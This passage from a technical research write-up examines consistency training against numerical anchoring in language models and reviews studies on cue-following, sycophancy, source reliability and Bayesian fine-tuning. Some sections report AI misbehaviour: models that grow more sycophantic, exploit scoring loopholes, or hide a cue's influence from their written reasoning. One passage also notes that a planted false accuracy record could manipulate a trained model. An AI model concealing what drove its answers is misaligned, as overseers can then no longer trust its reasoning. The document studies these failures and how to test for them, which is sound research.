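A more serious problem is that this wasn't really consistency training. The researchers describe the training data as the model's unbiased conversations, which suggests that the examples contained no anchors. If so, the model never practised giving its unanchored answer with an anchor present. The test was therefore closer to the control condition in the study by Chua and colleagues, which also had a limited effect. The result is weak evidence against consistency training, which nobody has properly tried on numbers.

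Three searches of arXiv found no newer study that trains a model on numerical anchors. The closest is *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), in which Gao, Jiang and Yan address extrapolation bias, the tendency to expect recent changes to continue further than they do. They fine-tuned models on the forecasts a rational forecaster would make from the same data. This corrected the bias on new data, in controlled forecasting experiments and in predictions of stock returns. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model turns numbers into forecasts, at least when the developer can calculate the right answer to use as the target.

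### Adapting the method to estimates

The first change should be to use the whole distribution of unanchored estimates as the target. A model that is unsure gives a range of estimates, so one recorded reply may be unusually high or low. Training on the median would teach the model to answer 200 every time, which would hide its uncertainty.

Imran and colleagues show how to extend rate matching to this case, though they haven't tested the extension. Let F(t) be the share of estimates at or below t when the anchor is present, and F₀(t) the same share without it. Training then reduces

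distance = ½ ∫ (F(t) − F₀(t))² dt

Suppose the model's estimates are 180, 200 and 220 without an anchor, and 200, 220 and 240 after an anchor of 240. The two shares differ by a third at every point between 180 and 240, so the distance is ½ × (1/3)² × 60, or about 3.3. Applying the earlier reward formula at each t and adding up the results gives the anchored estimates rewards of 6.7 for 200, 0 for 220 and −6.7 for 240. These rewards push the anchored estimates back down, and all of them reach 0 only when the two distributions are the same.

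This distance depends on the units, so the developer should first convert the estimates to logarithms, or to log-odds for probabilities.

A developer who can only fine-tune on recorded replies can approximate the same target by recording about 20 replies to each clean prompt and pairing each reply with a different anchor. The loss is cruder, however, because it doesn't measure how close two numbers are, so when the recorded answer is 200, 201 gets no credit for being closer than 900.

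The anchors must carry no information about the correct answer. Chua and colleagues picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct, because they wanted the model to ignore the suggestion rather than avoid it. If every anchor in a numerical training set is too high, a model could learn to answer low whenever a prompt contains a number.

The anchors must not correlate with the true values, or the model can use them as hints. To prevent this, the developer can group questions by the rough size of their answers and draw all the anchors in a group from the same range, such as 10 to 1,000. The developer can then check that anchors and true values within each group are uncorrelated.

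If the prompt also asks a comparative question, such as whether the library lent more or fewer than 240 books, the reply recorded from the clean prompt doesn't answer it. Output matching would therefore train the model to skip that question. Rate matching avoids this because it can score the final estimate alone.

Training also works better when the wording of the cue varies. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the cue and inserted it at different places in the prompt. After training, 63% of the effect of unfamiliar cues remained with the paraphrases, compared with 80% with a single wording. Varying the position may matter as much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that training usually worked much less well on cues in a position the model hadn't already seen.

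To find out whether the model has learned a general rule, the developer has to keep some types of anchor out of training entirely. One possible split is:

| | Used in training | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | Random-number generator, ticket, page number | Slot machine, phone battery, invoice code |
| Delivery | Label, background text | Comparative question, earlier turn, retrieved document |
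| Size | 10 to 1,000 | Below 10 and above 10,000 |
| Format | Digits | Words, such as "two hundred and forty" |

The test questions should also be new. Owusu and colleagues found that low and high anchors act through largely the same connections in a model, which gives some reason to hope that training on anchors of one size will transfer to others. It is less certain that training will transfer between different ways of delivering the number.

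The comparison also needs a control model that gets the same amount of training, but only on clean prompts. Any drop in the anchoring index that the control shares comes from fine-tuning in general. The training data should also include prompts with useful numbers, so that ignoring every number isn't the easiest way to reduce the loss.

### Keeping the model's own mistakes

Consistency training can't make the unanchored answer more accurate. If the library's records show 210 books a day and the model's unanchored estimate is 400, a perfectly trained model will still estimate 400, whatever number appears in the prompt.

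Irpan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their work on harmful requests by keeping only the prompts that the model already handled well. That is harder with estimates. If the developer keeps only questions that the model answers accurately, the model will know the answers to most of them, and anchors hardly affect answers it knows. Training is most useful on questions where the model is unsure, but its own answers to those are often poor.

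An alternative is to train for accuracy at the same time, as Pres and colleagues recommend for consistency training in general:

total loss = accuracy loss + λ × inconsistency

The number λ sets the weight on consistency. The accuracy term requires true answers for at least some of the questions, which can come from sources such as library records or forecasts that have since resolved. The accuracy term also rules out trivial solutions, such as giving the same answer to every question.

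Rate matching can drift in that direction because it recalculates the unanchored answers during training. Imran and colleagues describe an optional second reward that keeps those answers near their starting point. They didn't need it for multiple-choice questions, but it seems a sensible precaution for estimates.

Training can also make an existing fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. After this fine-tuning, the models tended to confirm wrong answers too.

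Activation matching raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and output matching raised it by 10.0. The first increase is reliable, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The second could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20. Both methods greatly reduced another fault, in which models exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, so consistency training doesn't strengthen every fault.

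Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the models they started with. Ordinary models usually respond well to clean prompts, but Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their recorded replies were often sycophantic too. This is plausible, although their example of a clean prompt asks for the divisor and gives the model no proposed answer to agree with. Perhaps the models had learned to reply with praise and confirmation regardless of the prompt.

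The danger is probably smaller for an instruction-tuned assistant. In the Llama models that Africa and Mani compared, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani recommend fixing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards.

The easiest way to train a bias into the model is to leave an irrelevant number in the supposedly clean prompt used to record its answers. Suppose every prompt comes from a form with "Page 3 of 12" at the bottom, and the developer adds and removes only the ticket number. If the page number already lowers the model's estimates, the recorded answers include that effect, and training teaches the model to reproduce it.

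### Hiding the number's influence

A model that reasons before answering sometimes mentions the irrelevant number, which warns a reader that it may have affected the answer. Output matching discourages this, because it trains the model to match replies that were recorded without the number in the prompt and so never mention it. The model may learn to stop mentioning the number while its estimates still shift toward it.

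Imran and colleagues tested output matching with verbal cues. Among the questions on which adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured, output matching substantially reduced the share of replies that mentioned the cue. This happened in both models, including for cues that weren't in the training data. In a control version trained only on clean prompts, the share stayed close to its original level.

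Part of the drop in mentions could be an artefact. When a cue has less effect, a larger share of the remaining switches is due to chance, and the model has less reason to mention the cue in those cases. But rate matching weakened the unfamiliar cues in Llama by about as much without a significant fall in mentions, so chance probably isn't the main explanation.

Rate matching avoids most of the problem because its reward depends only on the final answer, and the model can write anything in its reasoning. But in gpt-oss-20B, mentions of the cue used in training still fell significantly. Some models may rarely mention the cue in the first place. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 replies that had followed a cue and found that the models almost never mentioned it, even before training.

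In an anchoring test, the model's written reasoning is poor evidence that training worked. If a trained model never mentions "Ticket 850", it may have learned to ignore the number or only to leave it out of its explanation. The developer can find out which by changing the ticket number and measuring whether the estimates still shift. The developer can also compare how often the model mentions the number before and after training, among answers close to that number.

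## Checking that the model still learns from relevant numbers

A model can satisfy a consistency objective perfectly by ignoring every number in the prompt, so a developer has to test separately whether it still updates its estimates when a number is relevant.

### Correct cues lost influence too

Gupta and colleagues ran this check on multiple-choice questions. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with each of four methods (output, activation, attention and rate matching). Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B". The main test used 400 new questions, with six wordings of the suggestion in four positions.

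*Harmful following* is how often a wrong cue makes the model switch to the cued option on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Helpful following* is how often a correct cue makes the model give the right answer on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The researchers called a method selective if it clearly reduced harmful following and reduced helpful following by at most half as much. The table shows both reductions in percentage points.

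| Model and method | Fall in harmful following | Fall in helpful following | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output matching | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, activation matching | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 |
| Llama, output matching | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 |
| Llama, activation matching | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| Llama, attention matching | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 |
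| Llama, rate matching | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 |

None of the methods selectively reduced the influence of wrong cues. The ratio of 3.55 is an outlier because output matching barely reduced harmful following in Llama. The other ratios are above 1 partly because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so helpful following started at a higher rate and could drop by more. As a share of the starting rate, helpful following fell 0.84 to 1.06 times as much as harmful following, so correct and wrong cues lost about the same share of their influence.

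A comparison on identical questions gave the same result. On questions that Gemma answered wrongly without a cue, it followed a correct cue 66% of the time and a wrong cue 58% of the time before activation matching. After matching, these rates fell to 9% and 4%.

The training data arguably justified ignoring the cue. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (about 20%) were correct, while a random pick from four options would be correct 25% of the time. Ignoring suggestions becomes a problem after training, when they come from knowledgeable users.

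The training also worked best when the cue came before the question, as it had in training. In that position, the methods removed 72% to 97% of harmful following. When the cue came just after the answer options, activation matching removed only about 10% in Llama, and output matching increased harmful following. Rate matching still removed 75% in Llama. Training Gemma by output matching with cues in all four positions removed 93% of harmful following even when the cue came at the end of the prompt, but helpful following then fell by 67 points instead of 38.

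*Attention heads* are components that carry information between positions in the text. Gupta and colleagues also examined a few heads that they already knew helped cues affect the answer. Resetting these heads to their values from the prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cue's effect but left the mechanism in place. Later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made every trained model follow cues more, although it did the same to the original models. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after any further training.

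### Using the source to set the target

Gupta and colleagues tried to make output matching selective by changing its targets. One version used the answer key to keep the model's recorded answer when it was right, replace it with the correct answer when only the cue was right, and drop the example when both were wrong. Another version used Bayes' rule to shift the model's answer probabilities toward the cue, assuming the cue was right 80% of the time, and sampled the target from the updated probabilities.

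Both changes mostly weakened the training. In Gemma, the answer-key version reduced harmful following by 22.9 points and helpful following by 24.3 points, while the Bayesian version reduced them by 19.1 and 27.6 points. In Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful following.

A difficulty with the answer-key version is that the words "I believe the answer is B" are the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can judge the suggestion only by what it already knows about the question.

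With numbers, the model often has more information, because the prompt shows whether a figure such as 300 came from a random-number generator or a newspaper, even if it doesn't show whether the figure is correct. The developer could set the training target according to that source. In the library example, the target after a random 300 would be the unanchored estimates, which average 200 books a day. After the newspaper's report of 300, the target would be estimates averaging 220. This is an inference from the multiple-choice results and still needs testing, since nobody appears to have trained a model on numerical estimates this way.

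The source alone can't determine the target. Kawada and Kellis found that no rule based only on the source was best for any of their nine models, because a source has to be more reliable to help a model that already answers well.

### Learning when a source is reliable enough

Models can respond badly even when the prompt states how reliable a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models in its tests moved toward a predictor's answer when the prompt gave its accuracy as 25%, which is chance level, or as 0%. A predictor that is always wrong is evidence against its own answer, so at 0% the models should have moved away from it.

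*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) contains the closest test of training on source reliability. It uses questions with two possible answers. The prompt first gives evidence that makes one answer correct with probability p. A source then asserts the other answer and states r, the probability that its reports are correct. The model should switch only if r is greater than p. If r is 0.75, for example, the model should switch when p is 0.70 but not when p is 0.80.

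Yang and Yeung first trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist social pressure and update on testimony, without labels that depended on the source's reliability. They varied how much weight the training gave to updating. At the lowest weight, the model never switched for a reliable source and rejected a useless one 85% of the time. At the highest, it switched for a reliable source 97% of the time but never rejected a useless one. The untrained model switched for a reliable source 67% of the time and rejected a useless one 52% of the time. Training can't teach a model to use reliability if the correct response in the training data never depends on it. Similarly, consistency training in which every number is useless can't teach a model to distinguish useful numbers from useless ones.

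They then trained the model on examples covering many combinations of p and r. They used *preference optimisation*, which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one. The share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%, and the model required a more reliable source when its initial evidence was stronger. It was still too reluctant to switch, requiring r to be about 0.1 higher than it should have.

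Fine-tuning on the correct replies alone reached only 50%. Gupta and colleagues also relied on imitation when they tested altered targets, so preference optimisation might have worked better there.

The model had learned to use a source's stated reliability, but only in some forms. It made the right decision 81% of the time when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage, but only 43% when it gave counts such as "3 of 4". It also tended to rely on a source's claims about itself. When an independent audit contradicted those claims, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. Someone planting a false figure in a document could exploit this by adding a false accuracy record.

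*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports a related problem with numerical estimates. Six models read workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company kept. One source described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics. In one case, its 95% interval was 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when about 3.5 points would be normal.

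When this source disagreed with the other three, Claude Opus 4.5 moved its estimate 67% of the way from their average to the source's figure if the source's statistics were impossible, and 68% if they were valid. But when asked to review the impossible interval alone, the model identified the flaw every time.

A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced these shifts to 28% and 50%. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics fell too. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose shift fell from 48% to 26% for impossible statistics but only from 58% to 54% for valid ones. In three of the six models, the checklist either barely changed trust in the impossible statistics or increased it.

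A model trained to consider a number's source could learn to trust any figure that comes with technical language, so the training data should include impressive-sounding sources with poor records and plain-sounding ones with good records. Yang and Yeung tested this with a "senior expert" who was right only half the time. Their model kept its answer in 44% of cases before training and 85% after.

### Training models to resist and accept

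Training a model only to keep its answers can make it worse at accepting good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after training. But it also corrected its wrong answers 54 percentage points less often when given a reference note supporting the right answer.

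Training on both behaviours together largely fixed this case. Giving in fell by 26 points, and corrections rose by 1 point. But across four models and four sets of questions, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar link across models and methods for reducing sycophancy. Lower adoption of users' wrong claims tended to come with fewer useful updates, with a correlation of 0.90 among models with downloadable weights. A model may therefore adopt few wrong claims just because it rarely changes its answer.

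*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes balanced persuasion training, which uses equal numbers of examples in which the model should resist persuasion and in which it should accept it. The examples came from two small models discussing trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models generated several replies, some more persuasive, resistant or accepting than others, and the conversation continued from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Models were then trained with preference optimisation to favour the higher-scoring replies.

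Half the test questions required the model to keep a correct answer, and the other half required it to accept a correction. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

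On a separate test of misinformation, the resist-only model adopted false claims 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model and 60.8% for the original. But the resist-only model also accepted few valid corrections, so testing resistance alone would have led to choosing the wrong model.

In a smaller model with balanced training, the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative correctly predicted, about 96% of the time, whether it would switch. It had apparently learned to choose whichever answer it gave a higher probability. That works for trivia questions when the model gives the right answer the higher probability, but it may not work for estimates. A model that estimates a library lends about 200 books a day may rate 240 as equally plausible whether it comes from a newspaper or a random-number generator, although only the newspaper's figure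 is evidence.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

A developer can also train a model to imitate updates of the right size. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated airline customers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then found out which one the customer preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model had to work out the customer's preferences from the customer's choices.

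The researchers built a program that used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible set of preferences. They fine-tuned some models on this program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and others on recommendations that were always correct. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
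|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program reached 81%. Models probably learned more from its recommendations than from the correct answers because the recommendations showed what the evidence so far justified, whereas an early correct answer often depended on preferences the customer had not yet revealed. Bayesian training also raised Gemma's scores on tasks it had not been trained on, from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task.

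Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the Gemma models further in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayesian-trained model matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model, whereas the timing of a suggested price mattered a great deal in the T-shirt experiment.

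The researchers could also read approximate beliefs about the customer's preferences from the models' middle layers. Copying these beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the other one improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. The Bayesian training had therefore also changed how the model used its beliefs.

For the library question, this approach would use the rational estimate of 220 as the target, even if the records show 210, because one true value is a noisy guide to how far the evidence justified moving the estimate. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to continuous quantities. Gao, Jiang and Yan fine-tuned models on a rational forecaster's predictions, with encouraging results, but they did not test anchors from sources of different quality.

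Imitation failed in Yang and Yeung's experiment, but Qiu and colleagues got similar results from fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so imitation can teach updating in some tasks. A developer working with numbers should try both.

### A before-and-after acceptance test

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model to ignore irrelevant anchors. The developer then gives each version the same high and low figures, once from a random-number generator and once from a source whose figures justify an index of 0.50. The results below are invented.

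| | Justified value | Before training | Version A after training | Version B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, irrelevant anchors | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Index, informative anchors | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Source selectivity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Version A fails because its estimates now barely respond to good evidence. If the informative source reports 240 books instead of 160, the estimate should rise by 40 books, but Version A's rises by about 6. Its index for informative anchors was 0.10 too high before training and is now 0.42 too low. A test that used only random numbers would have made Version A look successful, because its index for those numbers fell from 0.35 to 0.05.

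Version B ignores the random numbers and gives the informative source nearly the right weight. Its index for informative anchors fell from 0.60, which was too high, so the fall was an improvement. A rule against any fall in this index would wrongly reject Version B.

Source selectivity can't decide the result alone. A model with indices of 0.30 and 0.80 has a selectivity of exactly 0.50, yet it moves too far in response to both kinds of number. A model should pass only if it meets all three of these conditions:

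1. The 90% interval for the irrelevant index lies between −0.10 and 0.10.
2. The 90% interval for the informative index lies within 0.10 of the justified value, here between 0.40 and 0.60.
3. The model's unanchored estimates are no less accurate than before training.

Version B would meet the first two conditions with intervals of 0.00 to 0.08 and 0.41 to 0.53, for example.

The developer should set the justified value before training and not recalculate it afterward. Suppose the model's estimates and the source's figures both have a standard deviation of 40 books, which gives the weight of 0.50. If training makes the model repeat nearly the same estimate every time, the standard deviation of its answers might fall to 10. The recalculated weight would then be about 0.06, and Version A's index of 0.08 would look almost perfect. But the model's estimates would be no more accurate than before,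 so there would be no better reason to ignore the source.

The test also needs a second informative source with a lower justified index, such as 0.20. Otherwise, a model could pass by moving its estimate halfway toward any figure with a named source. The developer should also test informative anchors, not only irrelevant ones, in the wordings and positions kept out of training.
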